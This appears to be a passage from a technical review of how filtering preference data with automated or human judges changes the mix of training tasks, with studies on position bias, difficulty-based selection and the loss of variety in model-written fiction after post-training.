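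Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges rely on position when they can hardly tell two responses apart. This is plausible because the summaries were all very similar, but the pairs on which verdicts reversed were barely more alike than the rest. Their average similarity was 0.876, against 0.868 for the other pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical.

Letting the judge answer "equal", with no other change, increased total disagreement between the two orders in six of the eight combinations, mostly because judges called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Disagreement fell by 44% to 65% when judges assessed four separate qualities, wrote out their analysis first and could call a tie. Much of the resulting agreement was on ties. Judges called a tie in both orders on 51% to 67% of comparisons and named the same winner twice on only 9% to 29%, so a developer who keeps only clear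 winners would discard most comparisons. Without human labels, the study cannot show whether the ties were correct.

### What survives the swap

A verdict that stays the same when the two responses swap positions is free of simple position bias, but it can still reflect another bias. Awuni and colleagues measured how much more often a response wins when the judge is from the same model family as the response than when the judge is from one of the other three families. The difference was 6.7 percentage points over all pairs, and it remained after they accounted for human verdicts on the responses. On the pairs whose verdicts stayed the same after the swap, it was 21.1 points.

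Part of this threefold increase comes from how the overall figure is calculated. It counts a reversed verdict as half a win for each response, so 55% of the pairs contribute no bias. Leaving them out would by itself raise the figure from 6.7 points to about 15. The rest of the increase may come from the change in the mix of pairs and judges, as Qwen contributes far more stable verdicts than Gemma. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating 21.1 as a corrected estimate of the bias.

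How the developer handles pairs whose verdict reverses when the responses are swapped still affects training. If the developer averages the two orders, as Lee and colleagues did, these pairs get soft labels of about one half, which dilute the judge's bias toward its own model family. If the developer drops them, the remaining labels are more consistent, but that bias makes up a larger share of the training signal.

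### One filter, two judges

Testing whether a filter keeps the right verdicts means checking the rejected ones too. In October 2026, Seo did this with images in *When the Judge Acts*, using 300 prompts about everyday life in ten countries, such as one describing a Chilean family lunch where the children finish their pastel de choclo. Each prompt had three or four images from different generators, and people had already rated how well each image fitted the prompt, from 0 to 1.

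The judge was Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text. It picked the best image three times, with the images in a different order each time. Seo then calculated the gain as the human rating of the judge's choice minus the average rating of all the images for that prompt, which is what a random choice would get on average.

Without any filter, the judge was barely useful, with a gain of 0.039 compared with 0.199 for always picking the highest-rated image. It chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with an expected 28%, and changed its choice when the images were reordered on 60% of prompts. The table shows the results when Seo kept only the prompts on which the judge agreed with itself or with another model.

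| Judge and filter | Prompts kept | Gain on kept prompts | Gain on rejected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B judge, same choice in all three orders | 40.3% | 0.141 | −0.030 |
| 4B judge, agrees with a weaker judge | 19.7% | −0.060 | 0.064 |
| 4B judge, agrees with CLIP | 49.0% | 0.099 | −0.018 |
| 8B judge, same choice in all three orders | 57.0% | 0.118 | 0.068 |

The order test worked very well for the 4B judge. On the rejected prompts, the judge picked a best-rated image 37% of the time, but its choices were on average slightly worse than random ones. A judge that chooses by position always fails the test because it picks a different image each time the order changes.

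Filtering by agreement with a second judge had the opposite effect. The weaker judge, SmolVLM2, chose one of the first two images in 93% of cases. Two judges biased towards early positions will often agree just because of that bias, so the filter kept their shared mistakes and rejected the 4B judge's better choices. Agreement with CLIP, an older model that scores each image separately and so cannot have a position bias, was a much better sign of a good choice.

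The 8B judge, a larger model from the same family, chose the first image 27% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Its gain without a filter was 0.097. The order test still rejected 43% of its prompts, but on those its choices beat chance by 0.068, more than the 4B judge's did overall. The filter left a slightly better set of decisions but discarded many good ones. Seo ran the 8B model in a compressed form, but a 4B model compressed in the same way behaved like the uncompressed version, so compression does not explain the difference between the two judges.

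The prompts that passed the 4B judge's test were no easier to judge than those that failed. The best and worst images were 0.45 points apart on the kept prompts and 0.40 on the rejected ones. The judge changed its answer on 63% of prompts where the images had similar ratings, but also on 54% of those where the ratings differed most. The test kept 43% of the prompts on which human raters mostly agreed and 38% of those on which they didn't, a small gap that could easily be due to chance. Results varied much more by country, with the test keeping 17 of the 30 Canadian prompts but only 4 of the 30 Chinese ones.

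Seo also tried keeping every prompt and using the majority choice across the three orders, which raised the 4B judge's gain on all 300 prompts from 0.039 to 0.065. This improvement is smaller than the filter's, but the filter covers fewer prompts.

### From images to text

The reasoning about position and shared bias also applies to text. Text judges favour responses because of their position, to very different degrees, and Kohli found that they tend to make the same mistakes. A filter that suits one text judge could therefore discard usable pairs when applied to another, and a developer who changes the judge would need to check the rejected pairs again. Awuni and colleagues reported reversal rates that fit this, but they did not compare kept and rejected verdicts with human ones.

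The percentages in Seo's study may not carry over to text or to larger models. A judge that chooses at random among three images will pick the same one in all three orders 11% of the time, and among four images 6% of the time. With two texts and one swap, a random judge passes half the time, so the usual test for text lets through far more guesses. The human ratings in the study also measure how well an image fits a request, which leaves less room for taste than asking which of two poems is better. Both judges were small, and Seo did not test a leading model or train anything on the selected images. Seo added the 8B judge and the analysis of rejected prompts after seeing the main results.

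### Filters that look for wrong labels

Filtering has worked better when the pairs already have labels and the judge looks for the wrong ones. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. Human annotators first checked a small part of the data using search engines and other tools, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. In the large automatic stage, they kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either a group of language models or their best reward model so far.

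In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. The researchers then swapped the preferred and rejected responses in the discarded pairs and added them back to the data. The final 8-billion-parameter model scored an average of 85.8 on seven benchmarks without these reversed pairs and 88.6 with them.

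The improvement from reversing the discarded pairs' labels suggests that many of these pairs were easy enough to judge but had the wrong label. If they had been too close to call, reversing their labels should have added only noise. But reversing a label can also replace a minority's taste with the majority's, and either change would raise scores on benchmarks that mostly accept only one answer as the correct winner.

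The human labels seem to have been essential. In a smaller experiment, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by 0.1 point, which could be chance, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar pairs labelled by people added 0.9 points compared with using them without such examples.

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) checked more directly whether a filter removes wrong labels or hard pairs. They had AI agents handle each customer-service request twice, once with instructions to do better and once with instructions to do worse on friendliness, clarity or solving the customer's problem. The conversation with the instructions to do better was automatically labelled as preferred. Two automated judges then compared the conversations in turn, and either could reject a pair by disagreeing with its label.

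Groups of three annotators judged 150 of the pairs. Before filtering, the majority agreed with 73.3% of the labels. After both judges had removed pairs, 104 were left and agreement was 84.6%. The annotators also rated their confidence from 0 for a guess to 2 for certain, and the average rose only from 1.49 to 1.51. Agreement among the annotators also rose only slightly. The filter therefore seems to have removed mistakes without leaving only the pairs that people found easy.

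Chang and colleagues had so few rejected pairs that they could have missed a difference in confidence of less than about 0.2 points. Confidence is also not the same as consensus, since two people can be certain of opposite preferences. Most of the first judge's rejections were right, since people agreed with the labels of only 14 of the 36 pairs it rejected. The second judge added almost nothing, because people agreed with the labels of 8 of the 10 pairs it rejected, about the same share as among the pairs that stayed.

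When a task's first pair of conversations failed, Chang and colleagues had the agents produce a new pair, up to twice. The first attempt failed for 355 of the 1,125 combinations of task and quality, and 230 of those 355 later produced a pair that passed. Some will have passed by luck, since each retry is another chance to pass. But a developer who blamed the prompt for the first failure would have discarded all 355 combinations.

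## What discarding hard-to-judge prompts does to coverage

When a developer drops every prompt that fails a filter's test, the training set gets smaller. Its coverage, meaning the range and proportions of the kinds of task in it, may change as well. The worry that creative and other subjective work will lose most has four steps:

1. Judges agree less often on subjective prompts than on factual ones.
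2. Filters keep the prompts on which judges agree.
3. The filtered set therefore contains a smaller share of subjective prompts.
4. A model trained on that set therefore handles subjective prompts worse.

The last step concerns finished models. The others concern data, so anyone with the counts from before and after a filter can check them.

### Three judges and a thousand prompts

Suppose a developer has 600 factual prompts and 400 creative ones, with one pair of responses for each. Three judges vote on every pair, and the developer keeps it only if all three agree. Each judge picks the response that most readers prefer with probability 0.9 on factual prompts and 0.6 on creative ones, independently of the other judges. They can agree by all picking that response or by all picking the other one, so the retention rate, which is the share of pairs that survives, is

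p³ + (1 − p)³

| | Factual | Creative |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs before the filter | 600 | 400 |
| Retention rate | 73% | 28% |
| Pairs after the filter | 438 | 112 |
| Share of the filtered set | 80% | 20% |
| Surviving labels that match most readers | 99.9% | 77% |

The creative share falls from 40% to about 20%. The size of the fall depends only on the ratio between the two retention rates:

creative-to-factual ratio after = ratio before × (creative retention / factual retention)

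In this example, the ratio of creative to factual pairs kept is 400/600 × 0.28/0.73, or about one to four. A stricter filter that kept 7.3% of factual pairs and 2.8% of creative ones would leave the same mix. But adding judges changes the mix. Creative pairs would make up 30% of those kept with two judges and 9% with five. Developers often add judges to make labels more reliable, and here that would remove most of the creative pairs.

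The filter also over-represents the majority's taste. If the judges' 60% reflects a 60–40 split among readers, the creative labels that pass the filter split 77–23.

A more lenient rule is to sample four pairs for each prompt and keep the prompt if any of them passes. Under this rule, 73% of creative prompts and nearly all factual ones survive, assuming the four pairs pass or fail independently. Creative prompts then make up 33% of the prompts but still only 20% of the pairs, so the developer would also have to limit how many pairs each prompt contributes.

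### Close pairs disappear first

In the example, all creative pairs are equally hard to judge, but in practice a good poem and a garbled one are much easier to compare than two competent poems. Suppose the gap is obvious in 80 of the 400 creative pairs, and each judge picks the readers' favourite in those with probability 0.9. In the other 320 the probability is 0.525, so the average is still 0.6. The filter keeps 73% of the obvious pairs and 25% of the close ones, which raises the obvious pairs from 20% of the creative data to 42%.

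Discarding hard-to-judge prompts removes three quarters of the close pairs, and the rest survive mostly by luck. Only 57% of the labels on these surviving pairs match what most readers prefer, barely more than the 52.5% that a single judge would achieve.

Human labels show a similar pattern. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark about who deserves responsibility and blame when something goes wrong. Two experts in social psychology independently answered each question with "high", "medium", "low" or "no", and the researchers kept only the questions on which the two agreed. Among the blame questions about invented scenarios, they kept about 95% of those labelled "high", 75% of "medium", 86% of "low" and 97% of "no". (These rates are approximate because a disputed question has two labels and the count before filtering uses only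 one.) Part of the difference comes from the scale, since "medium" has a neighbouring label on each side and "high" has only one. Even so, the filter removed a larger share of the questions about partial blame than of those about clear guilt or clear innocence.

Automated judges are also less accurate when both responses are at least acceptable. Chang and colleagues had 25 models score customer-service conversations by agents instructed to perform badly, acceptably or well. The models ranked a bad conversation below an acceptable one 73.2% of the time and below a good one 73.6% of the time, but ranked an acceptable conversation below a good one only 63.4% of the time. All these pairs had passed a filter, so the difference could be larger in unfiltered data.

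The tests with images give less support, since the prompts that passed Seo's order test were no easier to judge than those that failed. Position bias may have made easy prompts fail too.

Developers sometimes want narrower coverage, as Jia and colleagues did when they trained their writing judge on only the clearest pairs. That choice is easier to defend for a judge, which needs a reliable starting point, than for a policy that is supposed to learn what makes a story good rather than adequate.

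### When judges share a bias

The arithmetic so far assumes that the judges err independently. Suppose instead that all three judges follow the same cue, such as length, on half of the creative pairs and vote as before on the other half. The retention rate for creative pairs then rises from 28% to 64%. With factual pairs unchanged, the filtered set has 256 creative pairs and 438 factual ones, so the creative share is 37%, almost the same as before filtering.

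In 200 of the 256 creative pairs, the label records which response was longer, so most of the creative prompts now train the policy to write more. A developer who checked only the proportions would see little wrong, because the creative prompts are still in the dataset.

Real judges probably fall between the two cases. Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, though that was on a task about logical relations between sentences. The judges that nearly always favoured reasoning models' stories would probably have agreed with each other on most pairs, so an agreement filter would have kept those pairs even though the students who read them were almost evenly divided.

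People often disagree about subjective work, but automated judges may agree about it for bad reasons. Automated judges can also disagree about tasks with right answers. For example, the verdicts of Yagubyan's two small judges varied more on coding than on roleplay. The number of creative prompts a filter removes therefore depends on the judges as well as the prompts.

### What published filters have removed

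Developers rarely publish retention rates by kind of task, so it is hard to know how closely real filters resemble the example. Two of the clearest sets of counts come from work on data other than preferences. One is for Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which mixes invented scenarios with everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The other is for *ExpGuard* (2026), a dataset for moderating content in specialised fields, whose developers kept a prompt if at least two of three models assigned it to the same category of harm.

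| Filter | Kind of item | Before | After | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: two experts agree | Invented scenarios | 5,344 | 4,776 | 89% |
| | Everyday conflicts | 3,456 | 2,863 | 83% |
| *ExpGuard*: two of three models agree | Finance | 9,890 | 9,695 | 98% |
| | Healthcare | 10,120 | 9,281 | 92% |
| | Law | 6,450 | 6,217 | 96% |

The everyday conflicts are messier and more open to interpretation than the invented scenarios, and the experts disagreed about them more often, which fits the argument. But the effect on coverage was tiny, with everyday conflicts falling from 39.3% of the questions to 37.5%. They were retained at 0.93 times the rate of the invented scenarios, compared with a ratio of 0.38 in the example with creative prompts.

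One reason is that the experts had written definitions of each answer, practised on a pilot set and agreed on 87% of questions overall. Untrained judges comparing poems would agree less, but the result shows that a real gap in agreement does not always change the mix by much.

In *ExpGuard*, healthcare lost the most to disagreement between judges, but the routine removal of near-duplicates reduced coverage more. It took out 3,011 prompts, compared with 1,267 for disagreement. Healthcare's share of the data fell from 38.2% to 36.8% after the judges voted, then to 34.8% after near-duplicates were removed. A developer concerned about coverage needs to count prompts after every step, not just after the vote.

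Documentation for preference datasets describes exclusions without showing which tasks they affected. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with high disagreement. It has about 10,000 pairs, compared with about 12,000 in the fuller version that Zhang and colleagues used, so about one pair in six was missing. HelpSteer2's annotators disagreed about length twice as often as about aesthetic taste, and people can disagree about the length of almost any answer, so the missing pairs were probably not mostly poems.

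*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote a criterion for each comparison, and three of them then judged the pair by that criterion. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted even though they were applying the same criterion. This left 3,725 pairs. The paper does not break these losses down across its nine tasks, so a reader cannot tell whether generated music lost more pairs than answers to questions.

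*TOUMAII* (2026) is a dataset of preference pairs in which a model calls an external tool. Its developers generated 9.6 million candidate pairs and kept 46.8%. Most of the rejected pairs had two responses with the same score. The next largest group had long passages of free text in the preferred response, which the developers removed because they could not reliably check whether two differently worded passages meant the same thing. Even in this purely technical setting, discarding what is hard to judge favours tool calls with short, fixed values over calls that require the model to compose text. The retention rate ranged from 41.9% to 52.9% across the three data sources, but these figures do not show how it varied by type of task.

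A dataset's final counts alone can mislead readers about the effect of filtering. In *COIG-P* (2025), a Chinese preference dataset with about a million pairs, novel-writing supplies 7.2% of the prompts but only 3.4% of the pairs, while chat supplies 40% of the prompts and 70% of the pairs. Much of this gap comes from making about 20 pairs for each chat prompt and around six for most others. Without counts from before the filter, readers can't tell whether filtering also reduced the share of novel-writing.

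*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests whether AI agents make tasteful choices during long tasks. One of its filters removes "undecidable" questions by keeping only those on which every judge picks the labelled answer. Human reviewers who expressed a clear preference then agreed with the labels in 170 of 172 judgments. The benchmark is therefore reliable, but it covers only questions of taste on which all the judges already agree.

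### A filter that removed mathematics

A filter need not use judges' votes at all. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that some preference pairs are too difficult for a given model to learn from and that training on them does harm. Their method finds those pairs as follows:

1. Split the data at random into two halves and train a model on each half with DPO.
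2. Use each model to calculate the loss on the half it has not seen.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, so that every pair has three loss values, and average them.
4. Keep the half of the data with the lowest average loss, and train the final policy on it from easiest to hardest.

This is the ordinary DPO loss, which depends on the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, and higher when the rejected response has the higher reward. A pair therefore counts as difficult when training on the other pairs does not help a model predict its label. That could happen because the label is wrong, the task needs a skill the model lacks, or the annotator had unusual taste.

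The ranking is quite stable. Gao and colleagues trained four models ten times each on different samples of the data, and the models learned 300 test pairs in much the same order every time.

Compared with ordinary DPO, dropping the difficult half of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.5% to 28.9% for Mistral-7B and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that some of this gain came from longer answers. After adjusting for length, the gains were 12 and 7 points, still large for a method that discards half the data. Scores on MT-Bench rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points out of 10.

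Results on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, were worse:

| Model | Before preference training | DPO on all pairs | DPO on the easiest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

All four models did worse with the filtered data than with the full dataset, but only Mistral-7B collapsed. When Gao and colleagues kept 60% of the data instead of 50%, Mistral-7B regained most of its lost score, reaching 28.6. Its average over six general tests was 62.1, higher than with the full dataset (60.5) or the easiest half (58.4).

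Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the drop from 30.4 to 14.5 on GSM8K. Mathematics problems often ranked as difficult, so the filter removed many of them. The model also often reached the right answer but gave it in a chatty style, and GSM8K accepts answers only in a fixed format. Gao and colleagues do not separate the two effects, so the drop overstates by an unknown amount how much mathematics the model forgot.

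Gao and colleagues' examples also show that this kind of difficulty has little to do with taste. They give three pairs from the easy end of another dataset, three from around the 60% mark and three from the hard end, and none of the nine involves creative work. The pairs at the 60% mark involve adding an 8-digit number to a 15-digit one, drawing an inference about some cheerleaders, and translating a sentence from Japanese into Filipino. A program could check the sum instantly, and a filter based on agreement between competent judges would probably keep it.

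Some of the hardest pairs do look mislabelled. In one, the user asks for punctuation in a short phrase about a ferry trip, and the response labelled as better goes on to describe the coastline at length. But wrong labels do not explain the overall result, because training did not improve when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. Reversing the labels of discarded pairs did help in Skywork-Reward-V2, so the two filters were evidently removing different kinds of pairs.

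Difficulty also depends on the model. In tests with three sizes of Qwen-2.5, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A filter tuned for a small model would therefore discard pairs that a larger one could have used.

### Keeping only the hard pairs

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite. They calculate the same difference between implied rewards, using a separate preference-trained model, and keep the 10% of pairs where it is smallest, including pairs where the model favours the rejected response. If both teams measured difficulty with the same model, Gao and colleagues would discard this 10% first.

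Yet training on only the hardest tenth of the Skywork preference data also improved the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, from 17.5% with the full dataset to 19.4%. The experiments used different models to measure difficulty, so the results do not directly contradict each other. They suggest that chat benchmark scores can improve under filters that remove very different parts of the data, so a higher win rate is weak evidence that a filter preserved coverage.

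Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and tested them by category, which better shows the downsides of filtering. The table shows accuracy on two parts of the RewardBench benchmark. Chat-Hard contains subtle comparisons between chat responses, and Reasoning covers mathematics and code.

| Training data | Skywork: Chat-Hard | Skywork: Reasoning | RLHFlow: Chat-Hard | RLHFlow: Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
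| All pairs | 68.9% | 83.5% | 71.3% | 77.2% |
| Hardest 10% | 77.9% | 61.4% | 71.0% | 69.9% |
| Random 10% | 64.3% | 63.4% | 69.4% | 75.6% |

On the Skywork data, keeping only hard pairs raised accuracy on subtle chat comparisons by 9 points and lowered it on reasoning by 22. Nearly all of the reasoning loss came from having less data, since keeping a random tenth of the data lowered accuracy almost as much. On the RLHFlow data, the choice of pairs did matter, because reasoning accuracy fell by 7 points with the hard tenth and by less than 2 points with a random tenth.

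To show that a filter damaged a skill, researchers need to compare the filtered data with a random subset of the same size. Gao and colleagues do not report this comparison for GSM8K. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain their result, since DPO on the full dataset had already lowered Mistral-7B's score, and less of the same training would normally lower it less.

### Restoring the lost prompts

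The simplest remedy is a quota for each kind of task. In the example with three judges, 438 factual and 112 creative pairs survive. To restore the creative share to 40%, the developer could discard 270 good factual pairs, or collect about 640 more creative prompts and filter them the same way. A developer who ranks pairs by a score could instead keep the best half within each kind of task. This would have protected mathematics from the filter that Gao and colleagues used. They suggest a similar remedy, adding more mathematics questions to the training data.

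Quotas require someone to choose the categories and sort prompts into them. A quota for "creative writing" could still be filled with product slogans if all the poems disappeared. Quotas also don't prevent the loss of close pairs within a category. And if the filter rejects most creative pairs because the judges label them poorly, filling the quota means training on more of those labels.

Weighting needs no new data. The developer multiplies each surviving pair's effect on training by

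weight = 1 / retention rate

A creative pair then counts 3.6 times and a factual one 1.4 times, which restores the original ratio of 400 to 600. Survey researchers use the same correction when some groups answer less often than others. The weighting makes the results less precise because they depend more heavily on a few pairs. By the standard formula, the 550 weighted pairs give about as much precision as 444 equally weighted ones.

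The correction assumes that the surviving pairs resemble the discarded ones of the same kind, but they do not when the filter removes close calls. If 20% of creative pairs had an obvious gap before filtering and 42% do afterward, the share will still be 42% after weighting. The developer could weight obvious and close pairs separately, but this would give extra influence to the close pairs, whose labels are little more accurate than chance.

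Small categories make this worse. Seo's order test kept only 4 of the 30 prompts about China, so each of the four would need a weight of 7.5. If the test had kept none, no weight could restore the category. Weighting can therefore correct a moderate imbalance, but it fails for the categories that lost the largest share of their prompts.

When the prompt is sound and the pair was the problem, another option is to draw new responses. In Chang and colleagues' pipeline, the share of pairs that passed the filter fell from 68% on the first attempt to 45% and then 36% on the retries, but the whole process still cost only about 2.4 cents for each pair in the finished dataset. For creative prompts, drawing new responses would recover the prompt but not necessarily the close comparisons, because a new pair is most likely to pass if one response is plainly worse.

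The developer can also send the rejected prompts to people, who do not share the judges' biases to the same degree. In the example, the filter drops 288 creative pairs. If five people labelled each pair, the 1,440 labels would cost about $1,400 to $14,400 at Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 per label. The automated votes on all 1,000 pairs cost less than $30. At the scale of a real training set, most developers could afford human labels for only a sample of what they reject.

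A sample is still useful because it shows why the pairs failed. Jung and colleagues' judges declined to decide some pairs in which people had a clear favourite, and human labels can recover pairs like these. When readers split, asking more readers will not produce a winner, but the developer can keep the pair by recording the split as a soft label.

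## Whether training then favours easily judged tasks

The last step of the argument is that a model will be worse at creative work if a filter removes most of the creative prompts from its training data. "Worse" could mean that its poems get worse, that they stay good but are all alike, or that they improve more slowly than its mathematics. A model that always answers "Write a metaphor about time" with the same excellent sentence about a river has the second problem, which most benchmarks would miss because they score one answer at a time.

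### Quality when the mix of prompts changes

The cleanest test of quality is in *Where and What to Reward?* by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026). They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small raw model, on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and number of steps. The prompts came from competition mathematics, web questions (mostly scientific) or open-ended chat. The reward came from either a reward model or a checker that compared the final answer with a known one.

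| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Web questions | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

MATH500 tests mathematics. The other two columns give win rates on the chat benchmarks, and the AlpacaEval figures adjust for length.

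The last three rows differ only in the mix of prompts. Replacing half of the mathematics prompts with chat prompts raised the AlpacaEval score by 20 points and barely lowered mathematics performance. A filter that reversed this change would presumably lose those 20 points.

Training only on mathematics limited the models' improvement at chat but did not make them worse at it. With the checker, the AlpacaEval score rose from 4.3 to 29.9, a little under half of the gain from training on chat prompts. Some of this gain may reflect a basic skill that any training of this kind would teach, since a raw model often fails to give a complete answer to a request.

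The pattern also held for an 8-billion-parameter model and with a different judge. Chat training kept its lead on Arena-Hard (77.0 against 62.8) after an adjustment for length and formatting, so longer answers don't explain the pattern.

Yin and colleagues also varied the number of chat prompts. As it rose from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.8 to 46.4 to 61.2, while the MATH500 score rose only from 76.4 to 79.2. The larger sets also meant more training steps, which may explain some of the gain. Still, if mathematics needs few examples and chat needs many, even a filter that removed the same share of both would harm chat more.

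None of this is about fiction, and no human readers took part. *Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) did test writing. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on each of four kinds of task separately, then on all four together. A judge compared the model's answers with GPT-4's on the writing and role-play questions in MT-Bench.

| Trained on | Win rate in writing |
|---|---|
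| Nothing further | 74.2% |
| Mathematics | 74.2% |
| Coding | 71.6% |
| General-knowledge questions | 63.0% |
| Writing | 78.3% |
| All four, mixed together | 83.0% |
| All four in turn, writing last | 84.2% |

Training on mathematics did not lower the model's MT-Bench writing score, and the drop after training on coding is small enough to be noise, since MT-Bench has only ten questions of each type. Training on general-knowledge questions, where the model had to pick the right answer from a list, seemed to hurt writing. "Verifiable tasks" may therefore be too broad a category for predicting how training affects writing.

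Training on all the data gave the best results, even though writing made up less than a fifth of the prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the coverage argument, in which the danger is a falling share. However, the mixed training set still contained all 6,650 writing conversations. A filter, by contrast, reduces both the number of creative prompts and their share, and the number may matter more.

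Training on mathematics or code made the model's word choices more predictable on every kind of task, while training on writing made them less predictable. When the researchers trained on writing alone but sampled responses at a much lower temperature, the win rate rose from 78.3% to 82.5%, nearly matching mixed training. Mathematics training therefore probably improved the writing partly by making it less random. This helps when a judge reads one story, but it could make several stories more alike, and *Omni-Thinker* does not report how varied the stories were.

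Other comparisons are harder to interpret because more than the training mix changed. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found that open models with mathematics-heavy training scored 10 to 25 points lower on chat and creative writing than their own models, which they had trained on 7,500 real user requests. The two groups' training also differed in many other ways. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025), removing the training data on literature, the arts and ordinary life lowered scores on every benchmark, including technical ones. In *OPERA* (2026), training without the project's own synthetic examples cut the score on Creative Writing v3 from 71.9 to 28.6. Both drops may be partly due to having less training data.

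Bhaskar and colleagues' results also suggest that weak writing can be improved with little training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 55.0 on Creative Writing v3. After it was trained to imitate another model's answers to about 6,000 general prompts, it scored 78.5, and reinforcement learning on the user requests raised this to about 84. An automated judge gave all these scores, so they may partly reflect a style that automated judges tend to score highly.

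### Variety at each stage of post-training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, studied what post-training does to fiction. They used OLMo 32B, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training:

- the raw model
- supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers
- DPO on preference pairs
- reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that pass a check

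The researchers collected 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from guided writing workshops and 100 from a self-publishing site. They cut each story at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length, had every version of the model write five continuations from each cut, and compared these with the author's own continuation. The table shows results for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Measure | Authors | Raw model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
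|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic changes | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Variation in style between stories (authors = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Distance from the authors' style | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The first measure is the standard deviation of the changes in meaning between consecutive sentences, divided by the average change. A story scores higher if it stays on one subject and then jumps to another than if it moves in equal steps. By the end of training, the score was 22% below the authors' level.

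Post-training also shifted the emotional range from melodramatic to flat. Human authors wrote about 20% of their sentences in a tone of conflict, compared with 47% for the raw model and 7.5% for the final model. For neutral sentences, the figures were 29%, 13% and 45%. Li, Zhu and colleagues write that the final model ended up further from the human authors on these measures than the raw model had been, but their own percentages contradict this. On conflict, the raw model was 27 points too high and the final model about 12 too low, and on neutral sentences both were off by 16.

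The mistake matters because they use the claim to answer the objection that post-training only does what a good editor would do. The evidence on style is a better answer. Post-training moved the continuations away from the *New Yorker* style and made them nearly identical in style, whichever source the opening came from. On the same scale as the table's last row, the largest difference in style among the three sources was 0.61 for the human authors and 0.01 for the final model.

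The last column of the table matters most for the argument about easily judged tasks. It shows that RLVR, the stage that rewards checkable answers, barely changed the figures. Nearly all the narrowing had already happened during imitation and preference training. However, because RLVR came last, it may have had little variety left to remove.

*Narrative Flattening* makes no claim about whether readers found the flatter stories worse, and its design can't identify which data or rewards caused the change. The raw model continued plain text while the later versions received an instruction, so the first step reflects a change in prompting as well as training. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models mostly changed in the same direction between their raw and finished versions, though style was the least consistent.

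Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, come closer to isolating the effect of checkable tasks. They compared 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, including some that skipped imitation and DPO and went straight from the raw model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or general tasks. Each version wrote 16 stories for every prompt in a creative writing dataset.

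| Training | Variety of stories | Win rate against the raw model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model | about 6.9 distinct stories in 16 | – |
| Imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning | about 2.6 distinct stories in 16 | over 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | about the same as the raw model | about 50% |

The fully trained models wrote much better stories, at least according to GPT-4.1-mini, and far less varied ones. Reinforcement learning alone changed neither. So a model that trains only on tasks other than writing may simply fail to improve as a writer, and the loss of variety seems to come with the same training that raises quality. (The distinct stories are a statistical estimate of how many clearly different ones the 16 amount to.)

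The source of the example answers also mattered. Imitating reasoning from only two teacher models removed 62% of the raw model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks. A second version, trained further on answers from a wider range of sources, recovered part of the loss, but DPO then removed most of that gain. Both versions finished with little more than a third of the original variety. Their vocabulary became more varied as their stories converged, so a developer who counted only distinct words and phrases would have seen an improvement.

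### Similar answers within and across models

The same narrowing shows up in finished commercial models. Jiang and colleagues collected 50 answers from every model to each of 100 requests from Infinity-Chat, and found that one model's answers to the same request are usually very alike. Even when they doubled the temperature to add randomness and used min-p sampling, which keeps very random text coherent, 81% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.7 and 61% were above 0.8.

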